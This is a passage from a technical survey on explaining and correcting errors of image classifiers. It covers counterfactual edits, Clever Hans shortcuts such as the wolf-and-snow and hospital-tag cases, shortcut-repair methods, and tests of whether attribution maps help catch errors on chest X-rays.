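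| Average time per explanation | 2.8 s | 26.1 s | 34.8 s |
| Hiding the regions changes the class | 100% | 49% | 62% |

SEDC's two perfect scores follow from its design, since it involves no randomness and stops only when the class changes. For LIME, the last row shows that removing the highest-ranked regions left the predicted class unchanged in about half of the cases, so a region's high rank does not show that the prediction depends on it.

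#### Removing regions until the true class wins

SEDC stops at any change of class, which is often not enough for studying an error. In the earlier guitar example, hiding the fretboard would probably change "electric guitar" to "Labrador". SEDC-T, a variant by Vermeire and Martens, continues until a chosen class has the highest score. It ranks candidates by the chosen class's score minus the predicted class's score. With "acoustic guitar" as the target, SEDC-T would probably go on to hide the dog as well.

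Vermeire and Martens tested SEDC-T on errors by MobileNet V2, a small network that classifies everyday photographs. SEDC-T removed the cylinder from an image of a revolver that the network had called a "pencil sharpener". In an image of a beacon that the network had called a "missile", it removed clouds that resembled an exhaust plume. They also tested it on 30 images of tigers that the network had called "tiger cat", and it changed the prediction to "tiger" for 29 of them. In the examples shown in the paper, it removed parts of the head and fur rather than the background.

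In a larger test with 2,121 misclassified images from 20 classes, SEDC-T reached the true class within 15 seconds for 1,831 images, or 86%. Many failures involved pictures of more than one object. Of 57 images of computer mice that the network had classified as "desk", SEDC-T failed on 36, all of which also showed a desk. In another picture, the network classified the mouse as "fly" when it was the only thing left.

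The 86% shows that removing regions can usually correct an error, but not that the removed regions caused it. Vermeire and Martens did not report how often removing other regions of the same size would also have corrected the error. They suggest using the results to choose new training pictures, such as revolvers with a clearly visible cylinder, but they did not test this.

Removing regions also can't show that something is missing. If a classifier overlooks a tumour, there may be no region whose removal would change its output to "tumour". *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) makes this point about scans that a classifier labels clear, and generates a changed image for each one instead.

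### Swapping regions

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) add evidence to an image by copying regions from another photograph. For a misclassified image I, the user picks an image I′ that the network assigns to the true class. The method then looks for the fewest regions to copy from I′ to I that make the network predict the true class.

The copying takes place inside the network, between the grids of feature-map cells for the two images, f(I) and f(I′):

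f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

Here, a has one entry per cell, 1 for "replace" and 0 for "keep", ∘ multiplies cell by cell, and P rearranges the cells of I′ so that any of them can replace any cell of I. Trying every combination would take too long, so the method makes the best single swap, then the next best, until the predicted class changes. With a 7×7 grid, there are 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible first swaps, but testing each one only requires rerunning the layers after the grid.

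Goyal and colleagues used a network that recognises 200 bird species. They replaced cells of one photograph with cells from a photograph of a target species until the network's answer changed. This took 5.3 swaps on average when the target was a similar species and 7.4 when it was a random one. The best cell to replace was the same 78% of the time when they used another photograph of the target species, and 42% of the time when they changed the species. The choice of cell therefore depends more on the target species than on which photograph of it is used.

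One example is a red-winged blackbird that the network classified as a bronzed cowbird. The method copied a red wing spot into the photograph, where the bird's own spot is hard to see. This suggests that the network made the error because the main distinguishing feature was hidden. A map of the visible evidence would not show this cause directly.

The pictures that accompany these explanations are less reliable than they look. Goyal and colleagues paste the chosen patch into the photograph only as an illustration, and a cell can contain information from pixels outside the patch, as with Grad-CAM. Classifying the pasted image would be a direct test. Some swaps also make little sense, such as one that replaced the head of one bird with the legs of another. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (*Making Heads or Tails*, 2022) allow swaps only between matching parts, such as a head for a head.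 They report that this made the explanations 27% more consistent in meaning than those of a competing method.

### Generating a changed image

A generative model can change colour, shape and texture without leaving the edges of a pasted patch. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the usual goal as

minimise d(x, x̃) subject to f(x̃) < 0 and x̃ ∈ M

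where x is the original image, x̃ is the changed one and d is the distance between them. The score f becomes negative when the class changes, and M is the set of realistic images.

Most recent methods use a diffusion model to keep the image realistic. This is a network that has learned to remove noise from pictures. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, were the first to apply the approach to arbitrary ImageNet classifiers. Their method adds noise to the photograph until its details are gone but its rough layout remains, halfway through a 200-step process. It then removes the noise step by step. At every step it estimates what the clean picture would look like, runs the classifier on this estimate, and pushes the picture in the direction

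0.1 · g/‖g‖ − 0.15 · ∇d/‖∇d‖

Here g is the direction that raises the probability of the target class, and ∇d is the direction that moves the image further from the original. Dividing each by its length lets the same two settings work for different images and classifiers.

With ordinary classifiers, this produced almost invisible changes. One network gave "weevil" a probability of 0.99 for a picture that still looked like the original ladybug. Augustin and colleagues therefore added a second, robust classifier, which was trained against adversarial examples and responds to more visible features. They took g from the robust classifier, but rotated it to within 30 degrees of the direction that most quickly raises the original classifier's probability for the target class. A small step along the rotated g still raises that probability.

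A study with 20 people compared the method with two older ones, using a robust classifier that needed no helper. Participants found the changes meaningful in 62% of the pictures, compared with 48% and 39% for the older methods. They considered only 35% of the pictures realistic.

#### Whose evidence the picture shows

The helper makes the changes visible, but those changes may then reflect the helper instead of the classifier under study. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* with seven networks, one of which was untrained and had random weights. As expected, the random network never assigned the images generated for it to the target class, but five trained networks assigned between 14% and 23% of those images to that class. The recognisable features must have come from the helper, since the random network contained no information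 about the classes.

The helper also mattered for trained networks. With it, ConvNeXt, one of the most accurate, assigned 95% of its own generated images to the target class, while four other trained networks did so for 28% to 54%. Without it, the share fell to 83% for ConvNeXt and to between 1% and 20% for the others.

Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every generated image that the classifier under study doesn't assign to the target class. This would remove all of the random network's images, but it would not show how much of the change in the remaining images came from the helper.

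Several newer methods do not use a robust helper. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses an attribution map to choose the region that a diffusion model then edits. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that outside generators neglect the classifier's decision boundaries. Their method moves the image's internal representation across the boundary and converts the result back into an image. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds the classifier into the generator and lets the user switch named concepts on and off. That design seems unsuited to explaining an error by a classifier already in use.

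#### A test with known shortcuts

Bender and colleagues tested whether generated images help repair a classifier. They trained networks on data with a known shortcut. In one dataset, portraits with a copyright tag in the corner tended to show people smiling. In another, all malignant tissue samples came from one hospital and all benign ones from another.

The SCE method trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradient rather than the classifier's own, which makes it less likely to exploit tiny irregularities. At every step, it also undoes unneeded changes by restoring the original pixels.

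The table compares SCE with three other diffusion methods, each used to explain a ResNet-18. "Confirmed" is the share of successful changes that also changed the prediction of a separately trained copy of the classifier. To measure "errors removed", the researchers had a simulated user with perfect knowledge propose new training data based on the generated images, then retrained the classifier and tested it on data without the shortcut.

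| Method | Tag: class changed | Tag: confirmed | Tag: errors removed | Tissue: class changed | Tissue: confirmed | Tissue: errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34% | 56% | 38% | 57% | 29% | 7% |
| DiME | 89% | 12% | 3% | 93% | 45% | −4% |
| FastDiME | 58% | 15% | 8% | 78% | 60% | 16% |
| SCE | 94% | 100% | 70% | 53% | 100% | 22% |

DiME changed the class for 93% of the tissue samples, yet retraining with its images made the classifier slightly worse, so changing the class often is not enough to improve the classifier. The "confirmed" column may favour SCE, because both SCE and the check use copies trained to imitate the classifier. The reduction in errors is stronger evidence, although the test assumed perfect knowledge, which a real user would not have. Even with that advantage, SCE removed only about a fifth of the errors on tissue samples, and it failed to change the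 class for nearly half of the samples.

### What can spoil the test

#### Side effects of the edit

As in deletion tests, the classifier may change its answer because of the fill-in. A researcher can check for this by hiding other regions of the same size and seeing how often the answer changes. The black patch in the test with huskies and human heads was a similar control.

It also helps to repeat the edit with a different fill-in. Vermeire and Martens expect blurring to work well when fine details matter, and average colours to work well when shapes and edges matter. For the chihuahua, the nose remained part of the explanation with every fill-in and segmentation they tried.

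If the classifier's answer doesn't change after an edit, the evidence may still be in the picture. In Lindl and colleagues' work, for example, an inpainting network restored the rose hips. It is therefore important to look at the edited picture before concluding that a region doesn't matter.

#### Several changes at once

A generator may change more of the image than is needed to change the classifier's prediction. Diffusion models used for this purpose have usually been trained on the same images as the classifier, so they may have learned the same associations. If most wolves in those images stand in snow, a diffusion model that turns a husky into a wolf could also add snow, even if the classifier doesn't use snow to identify wolves.

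One remedy is to restrict where the generator may edit. *FiRe* (2026) notes that a fixed region may not suit evidence that shifts during editing, so *MaskDiME* (2026) updates the region using the classifier's gradients. Another remedy is to test the changes separately. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) copies parts of the generated image back into the original and records how the prediction changes. If the generator added both snow and a longer snout, this could show which one changed the prediction.

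#### Several possible edits

An image can have more than one minimal edit. Suppose three patches of snow each add 0.3 to the probability of "wolf" and nothing else matters. With all three visible, the probability is 0.9. Hiding one leaves 0.6, and hiding any two leaves 0.3. Each of the three pairs of patches is an irreducible set, but SEDC returns only one pair, so the patch it leaves out could seem irrelevant.

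SCE blocks the changes it has already made to an image so that it can find others that also change the classifier's answer. With a blond-hair classifier, darkening the hair changed the answer, but so did altering features associated with men or women. The second edit showed that the classifier relied partly on those features as a shortcut, which someone who saw only the darker hair would have missed.

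#### Edits too small to see

The smallest change that corrects an error is often an adversarial example, and a person can learn almost nothing from it about the cause of the error. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) warn in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* that standard gradient methods tend to produce such changes. Running the edited image through other classifiers helps to detect them. If only the original classifier changes its answer, the edit may exploit a peculiarity of that network. But it could also have exposed a real shortcut that the other networks don't use, so a person still needs to examine the edit itself.

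People correct errors differently from algorithms. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) showed 42 people 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified, along with the wrong and the right answer. The participants edited each digit to help the network classify it correctly. Even participants asked to make the smallest possible change altered the images more than three of the four algorithms did. The network's average confidence was 0.94 for the human edits and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the algorithms' edits.

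In a small pilot with five people and 30 sketches, the network had labelled one sketch of a helicopter a "mushroom". People added rotor blades, while the algorithms changed scattered pixels or found no solution. If adding the blades corrects the label, that shows the network can use them, but it doesn't prove that their absence was the only cause of the error. Anyone with a drawing program can run this kind of test and know exactly what they changed.

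## Tracing errors to a misleading cue in the training data

Editing one photograph can show that snow made a classifier answer "wolf". To find out how many other photographs the classifier gets wrong for the same reason, we have to look at many images, including those it was trained on.

### The wolf and husky experiment

The best-known evidence that explanations can expose a shortcut is an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple linear model, and its inputs came from an early layer of the Inception network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

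Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

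| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably made the shortcut much easier to see, but the experiment doesn't show how often they would do so in practice. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. The same students also answered twice, and no comparison group took a second look without explanations. Some of the change may therefore come from having more time or from the hint to look at the pictures again.

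The fault was also unusually easy to find. Snow separated the classes perfectly in the training photographs, both test errors suggested it as the cause, and 12 students suspected it before seeing any explanation. The students never judged a sound classifier, so we don't know whether maps that included some background would have made them distrust one too.

A bachelor's thesis at Utrecht University, *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME* (van Busschbach, 2023), repeated the experiment without participants. It used 20 new training photographs and a logistic regression on the raw pixel colours, which classified seven of ten test photographs correctly. LIME highlighted snow in a picture of a wolf and in one of a husky, along with a few other regions, such as the wolf's leg. The highlighted regions shifted somewhat with the random seed, and also when LIME filled hidden parts of the image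 with black instead of grey.

The map for an image of a husky without snow was blank. Hiding regions behind grey patches never adds snow, so the classifier labelled every altered copy "husky" and all the coefficients were zero. The thesis concludes that LIME can reveal an obvious bias but is too unstable for subtler ones. Three maps of such a crude classifier are weak evidence for a general conclusion, but the blank map illustrates a problem that also affects better classifiers.

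### When the cue is missing from the picture

A model that relies on a shortcut can make errors when the shortcut is missing. In an experiment from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a model learned to rely on a red patch in training pictures of sheep. It then often classified sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep in one of these misclassified pictures. This did not reveal the cause of the error, because the patch was missing from the picture.

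The researchers found the patch by identifying the training image that had most influenced the prediction, then mapping which of its pixels were responsible. This method points directly to the fault, although the published example is one picture with a planted cue.

A sensible-looking map of a misclassified image doesn't rule out a shortcut. Explaining some correctly classified images of the true class can also help, since these are more likely to contain the cue.

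### Grouping explanations with SpRAy

Looking through thousands of maps by hand is slow, and it is easy to miss a pattern that appears in only some of them. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups so that a person needs to look at only a few from each. It works as follows:

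1. Compute an attribution map for every image of a class. The original method uses layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar the maps are to each other and group them by spectral clustering, a standard algorithm.
4. Look at examples from each group and decide whether the highlighted evidence is legitimate.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, describe the mathematics of the third step. A common measure of the similarity between maps hᵢ and hⱼ is

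sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for very different ones. With S as the table of all similarities and D as a diagonal matrix of its row sums, the algorithm computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of

L = I − D⁻¹S

Each well-separated group of maps produces one eigenvalue near zero, so the number of eigenvalues before a jump in the sorted list suggests the number of groups. Suppose there are four maps in two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between pairs. Every row of S adds up to 2.2, and the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0.18, 1 and 1. The jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups. The eigenvector for 0.18 is (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates the pairs by giving 1 to both maps in one pair and −1 to both maps in the other.

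#### Horses, boats and aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that is not a neural network. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in 20 classes, it recognised horses almost as well as a neural network, with an average precision of 80% compared with 82%. SpRAy sorted the maps for "horse" into four groups. One group highlighted horses and riders, and another highlighted hurdles and other parts of the setting. The other two highlighted a tag naming the picture's source, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed when compiling the dataset.

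Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions.

Lapuschkin and colleagues had already seen the tag in individual maps, so the "aeroplane" class is a better test of the clustering. The neural network needed square images, so the software had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when inspecting the maps for all 20 classes by hand.

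If the dataset has boxes around the objects, researchers can use a simpler check that needs no clustering. For each image, they divide the average positive relevance per pixel outside the boxes by the average inside them. A high ratio means that the maps place much of the evidence in the surroundings. The Fisher vector classifier had a high ratio for boats, which it recognised mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture. This explains why it classified a shipwreck on dry land as an "aeroplane".

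#### How well the grouping works

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy to larger datasets by plotting the maps as points in two dimensions, where a person can look for isolated clusters. Someone still has to recognise what a cluster means.

Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could sort images by a cue they knew was there. It failed to produce usable groups for four of nine dataset versions, including both in which the cue was whether a portrait showed a man or a woman. Some of the successes needed extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't know the cue could have repeated them. They also point out that maps from deeper layers can separate cues that overlap in the picture, such as colour and texture.

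### Confirming the cue

Lapuschkin and colleagues edited pictures to test what the maps suggested. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer classified it as a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled it "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected the neural network.

The same edit on many images measures how strongly a classifier relies on the cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a score for this:

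score = P( f(x with the cue added) = c | f(x) ≠ c )

Here c is the class associated with the cue, f is the classifier's answer and x is an image without the cue. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 200 huskies on grass. If adding snow changes 150 of its answers to "wolf", the score is 0.75. Adding an equally large patch of sand would serve as a control.

Researchers can also measure the effect without editing any images, by grouping the test images by class and by whether they contain the cue, then calculating the accuracy for each group. Suppose 49% of the images are wolves in snow, 49% are huskies without snow, and wolves without snow and huskies in snow make up 1% each. A classifier that relies only on snow is right 98% of the time. Its accuracy is 100% on each of the two common groups and 0% on each of the two rare ones, so its average group accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing,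 and its worst group accuracy is 0%.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) studies how to test a cue's location as well. It maps where a trained model relies on shortcuts in different images, then intervenes on those regions inside the model to see whether performance changes.

### Shortcuts in medical images

Medical datasets often combine images from several hospitals, whose equipment and patients differ. These differences can mislead a network, as with the pneumonia network that recognised hospitals by a metal token. Adebayo and colleagues cite another network, for detecting hip fractures, that relied on the type of scanner. They also cite *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a paper on chest X-rays by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee whose title states its conclusion.

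Delzer and Bender measured how much such a cue can reduce accuracy. They used microscope images of healthy tissue and breast cancer metastases from two hospitals, one with pinker images and the other with more purple ones. They selected 1,000 images so that 98% of the healthy samples came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous samples from the other. A ResNet-18 trained on 800 of these images classified 99% of the other 200 correctly. Its accuracy was 55.3% on a test set with equal numbers from all four combinations of hospital and diagnosis, and 9.2% on the worst combination. The colour difference between the hospitals is real, but Delzer and Bender created its strong link with the diagnosis by choosing the images.

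#### Lung cancer scans

In *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (June 2026), Poudel and Veksler started from the errors instead of a known cue. They trained three networks to detect lung cancer in CT scans: a ResNet-50 (98.6% accuracy), a smaller convolutional network (97.9%) and a vision transformer (93.8%). LIME mostly highlighted regions inside the lungs when the networks were right, and regions outside them, such as the chest wall or the background, when they were wrong.

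This pattern is a good reason to suspect a shortcut, but the study doesn't establish one. Poudel and Veksler don't report how many maps fit the pattern, and there were few errors to examine. The three accuracies would fit a test set of 144 images, with 14 errors in total. The researchers also didn't test whether covering the regions outside the lungs corrected any errors. A network that finds no clear sign of cancer in the lungs might produce a map with weak, scattered highlights even if it has learned no shortcut.

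The correlation between the three networks' predictions was 0.99 or higher, but the correlation between their LIME maps was only 0.22 to 0.25. Poudel and Veksler conclude that the networks reach the same answers through different reasoning. That may be true, but they don't report how well repeated LIME runs on the same network agree, so some of the difference could be sampling noise.

### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

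In the wolf experiment, the students had two revealing errors to guide them. Other researchers have tested whether explanations work without such help. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) introduced four kinds of fault: a misleading cue, wrong training labels, partly reset weights and test images unlike the training images. It also asked 54 people to identify defective models from attribution maps. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) cite this test as part of the evidence that people struggle to find misleading cues with explanations. They add that where attribution methods did detect such cues, the researchers knew in advance what to look for.

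Adebayo and colleagues designed the 2022 experiments to remove that advantage. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They used their score to confirm that one set of models relied on the cue (above 0.85) and another did not (below 0.1). They then compared the maps that four gradient-based methods produced for the two sets, but did not test LIME.

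When the image contained the tag and the model relied on it, the maps usually highlighted it. The blur was much harder to detect. The maps also highlighted the tag for models that didn't use it. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. For plain gradients on dog photographs, the average similarity was 0.71 for models that used the tag and 0.76 for models that didn't, so a highlighted tag was no evidence that the model used it.

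For images without the tag, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave fairly different maps for the two sets of models, with similarities between 0.32 and 0.42. But someone who has only the faulty model can't make this comparison, and its maps wouldn't reveal a tag that isn't in the picture.

#### A test with 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants knew that the classifier might rely on a misleading cue. The table gives the median answers. TCAV measures how sensitive the classifier's prediction of a class is to a concept, such as the tag, that the user defines with example pictures.

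| Explanation | Faulty classifier, not warned | Faulty classifier, warned | Sound classifier, not warned | Sound classifier, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV tended to reject the faulty classifier. The explanations lowered the median answer of people without a warning from 4 to 3, but 3 is only the middle of the scale, and the training images lowered the rating of the sound classifier just as much.

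#### Replies and open questions

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues after all. It proposes a score for comparing different types of explanation, based on the differences between explanations of models with and without the cue. Such a difference shows that the explanation contains information about the fault, but not that a person with only one model would notice it.

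Planted faults are also an imperfect substitute for real ones. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that a planted cue must be easy enough for the model to learn but should also look natural, and that success depends heavily on which images people inspect. The husky in snow was a lucky choice of image. Telnoff and colleagues found, encouragingly, that LIME can highlight identification codes on scanned documents, but earlier research had already identified those codes as a shortcut.

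On this evidence, attribution maps are more useful for checking a suspected cue than for discovering one. Sorting errors by hospital, camera, date or background is a sensible way to look for possible cues before making any maps.

### Removing the shortcut

The most direct remedy is to break the link between the cue and the label in the training data, for example by adding photographs of huskies in snow and wolves on grass. More photographs of wolves in snow would not help.

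A cue that is small and always in the same place, such as a tag, may be easier to remove. But the edit must not leave a new cue behind. If a black box covers the tag only in horse pictures, the classifier can learn to associate the box with "horse". Covering the same corner in every picture avoids this. The aeroplane problem required different padding.

Removing a shortcut can lower accuracy on the original test set even when it improves the classifier, so someone who looks only at that test set may keep the worse version. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed many words that would not be useful elsewhere, the accuracy of a text classifier for messages about atheism and Christianity fell from 94.0% to 88.6% on the original test set but rose from 57.3% to 69.0% on a new collection of web pages.

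#### Repairing a trained classifier

When new data is scarce, there are ways to correct an existing network. Delzer and Bender compared five:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each combination of class and cue.
- Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the combinations on which it does badly.
- P-ClArC finds the direction v in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the cue and replaces the activity a with a − v·vᵀ(a − z), where v has length 1 and z is the average activity without the cue. If the activity along v is 5 with the tag and 1 on average without it, the formula sets it to 1 for every image.
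- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to changes along v.
- CFKD generates counterfactual edits and asks an expert whether the true class has changed. If only the cue has changed, the edited image joins the training set with its original label.

The next table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations, with the worst combination in brackets. The balanced-hospital version of the tissue data has equal numbers of healthy samples from both hospitals, but 98% of the cancerous samples still come from one. In the third dataset, the network has to classify ovarian follicles by maturity. Mature follicles tend to be larger, but size is not a valid criterion. Delzer and Bender did not artificially strengthen the link between size and maturity.

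| Method | Tissue, both classes skewed | Tissue, healthy class balanced | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.3% (9.2%) | 75.4% (42.1%) | 72.5% (48.1%) |
| DFR | 63.2% (23.0%) | 81.8% (60.5%) | 82.7% (70.8%) |
| Group DRO | 72.6% (53.9%) | 81.0% (75.6%) | 79.2% (66.7%) |
| P-ClArC | 72.1% (62.6%) | 81.5% (65.3%) | 76.6% (66.7%) |
| RR-ClArC | 81.3% (68.7%) | 75.1% (54.9%) | 79.8% (66.7%) |
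| CFKD | 78.7% (45.9%) | 75.4% (36.2%) | 83.9% (66.7%) |

CFKD had the best average on six of the nine dataset versions in the study, but on the tissue data with a balanced healthy class it left the average unchanged and worsened the result for the worst combination. Its overall lead also calls for some caution because Bender helped invent CFKD, and a separate classifier trained on balanced data stood in for the expert. DFR was also at a disadvantage on the tissue data, where it had only 32 images for retraining.

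All the methods except CFKD need labels that mark which training images contain the cue. The results in the table use the correct labels. Results were generally worse with labels from SpRAy.

#### Checking the repair

The best check is to measure accuracy on each combination of class and cue, using images that played no part in the repair. Training accuracy can't replace this check. The uncorrected tissue network classified every training image correctly, including the few unusual ones, because it had memorised them.

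Each combination also needs enough images for a reliable accuracy estimate. Delzer and Bender's validation sets for the tissue data had only two images for each rare combination, so the measured accuracy on each could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They consider this too few to choose reliably between versions of a repaired network. The rarest combination in the follicle test set has about 12 images. If the true accuracy is around 50%, the standard error with 12 images is about 14 percentage points, compared with 5 points with 100 images, so the small differences between methods in that column mean little.

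Repeating the editing test shows whether the classifier still responds to the cue. If it doesn't, pasting the tag onto other pictures should no longer change their predicted class. Testing images from a new source, such as another hospital, can show whether the repaired network has switched to a different shortcut that the original images share. The photograph that started the investigation should also be tested, but only if it was not used for retraining, because the network could have memorised its label.

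## Whether explanations help catch errors

The methods described so far start with an image already known to be misclassified. Once a classifier is in use, its images usually have no labels to show which answers are wrong. An explanation would be much more useful if it could warn of errors in this situation. For example, if a network reports pneumonia because of something outside the patient's chest, the map might reveal this to a program that checks every map or to the doctor who reads the scan.

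### Confidence as a baseline

Classifiers tend to be wrong more often when the probability of the predicted class is low. In 2017, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this probability as a baseline for detecting errors. It needs no extra computation, whereas a LIME map takes about 1,000 runs of the classifier. To be worth the extra computation, an explanation has to detect errors better than this probability does, or improve detection when the two are combined.

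Researchers usually compare such warning signs by the area under the curve (AUC) for failure detection. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three correct decisions score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.5. The correct decision has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5. A score with an AUC well below 0.5 is still informative, but wrong decisions tend to have the higher values.

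### A test on chest X-rays

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether attribution maps improve on a classifier's confidence as a way to catch errors when the classifier is used at a new hospital. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. The 25,554 test images came from other NIH patients, from Stanford Hospital and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network classified each image for up to 12 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. Each image-finding pair counted as one decision, for a total of 303,768 per network.

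A network flags a finding when its probability p exceeds a threshold t, which the researchers set using NIH data. They measured confidence by the decision margin:

m = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

With a probability of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.3, the margin is 0.41 + 0.85, or about 1.25. The further the margin is from zero, the more confident the decision. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and hospital, so there were many errors to detect.

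#### The enrichment score

To turn each map into a number, Chapagai and colleagues calculated how strongly it concentrates on the chest. They outlined a region R around the lungs and heart in each image and defined the enrichment score as

E = (share of the map's positive attribution inside R) / (share of the image that R covers)

E is the share of the attribution that falls inside the region, divided by the share of the image that the region covers. If the region covers half the image and contains 80% of the attribution, E is 1.6. If the attribution is spread evenly over the image, E is 1. Dividing by the region's size matters because hospitals frame the chest differently, so the region covers more of some images than others.

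If sensible-looking maps accompany correct decisions, correct flags should have higher enrichment than wrong ones. The table shows the AUC of each score for flagged findings, using Grad-CAM maps. "Mirror" measures how closely the network's probabilities for an image and its mirror image agree, another simple sign of confidence. The last two columns combine the scores, with weights fitted on a separate half of the NIH test patients.

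| Network and source | Flags (wrong) | Margin | Mirror | Enrichment | Margin and mirror | With enrichment added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 9,296 (5,908) | 0.646 | 0.549 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 480 (226) | 0.607 | 0.616 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 1,160 (656) | 0.685 | 0.489 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| Transformer, NIH | 9,603 (6,267) | 0.660 | 0.579 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
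| Transformer, Stanford | 679 (330) | 0.656 | 0.612 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 1,502 (946) | 0.681 | 0.550 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

Enrichment was nearly useless for catching errors in five of the six rows and did worse than the margin in all six. Adding it to the confidence scores raised the AUC by at most 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011.

The margin is itself only a modest detector, but it has some practical value. For DenseNet in Hanoi, keeping only the half of the flags with the largest margins lowered the share of wrong flags from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%. At NIH, selecting by enrichment raised the share of wrong flags from 63.6% to 64.8%.

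#### Why the relation reversed

Enrichment was clearly informative only for DenseNet in Hanoi, which is also where adding it did the most harm. At NIH, after accounting for confidence, maps that concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to accompany a wrong flag, so the fitted combination gave enrichment a small negative weight. In Hanoi, such maps were more likely to accompany a correct flag, so the combination fitted at NIH pushed the score in the wrong direction, and its AUC fell by 0.023. LIME and SHAP maps for DenseNet changed similarly, with AUCs of 0.496 and 0.454 at NIH but 0.600 and 0.556 in Hanoi, so the reversal isn't specific to Grad-CAM.

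Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the change to the mix of findings. In DenseNet's NIH maps, a typical flag for an enlarged heart has an enrichment of about 1.9, and one for infiltration, a hazy area in the lung, about 1.4. Suppose a hospital has 100 flags of each kind, and every flag has the typical enrichment for its finding. Enrichment then can't distinguish right from wrong flags within either finding. But if 40 of the heart flags and 60 of the infiltration flags are right, enrichment's AUC over all 200 flags is 0.40. At another hospital, where 60 of the heart flags and 40 of the infiltration flags are right, the AUC is 0.60.

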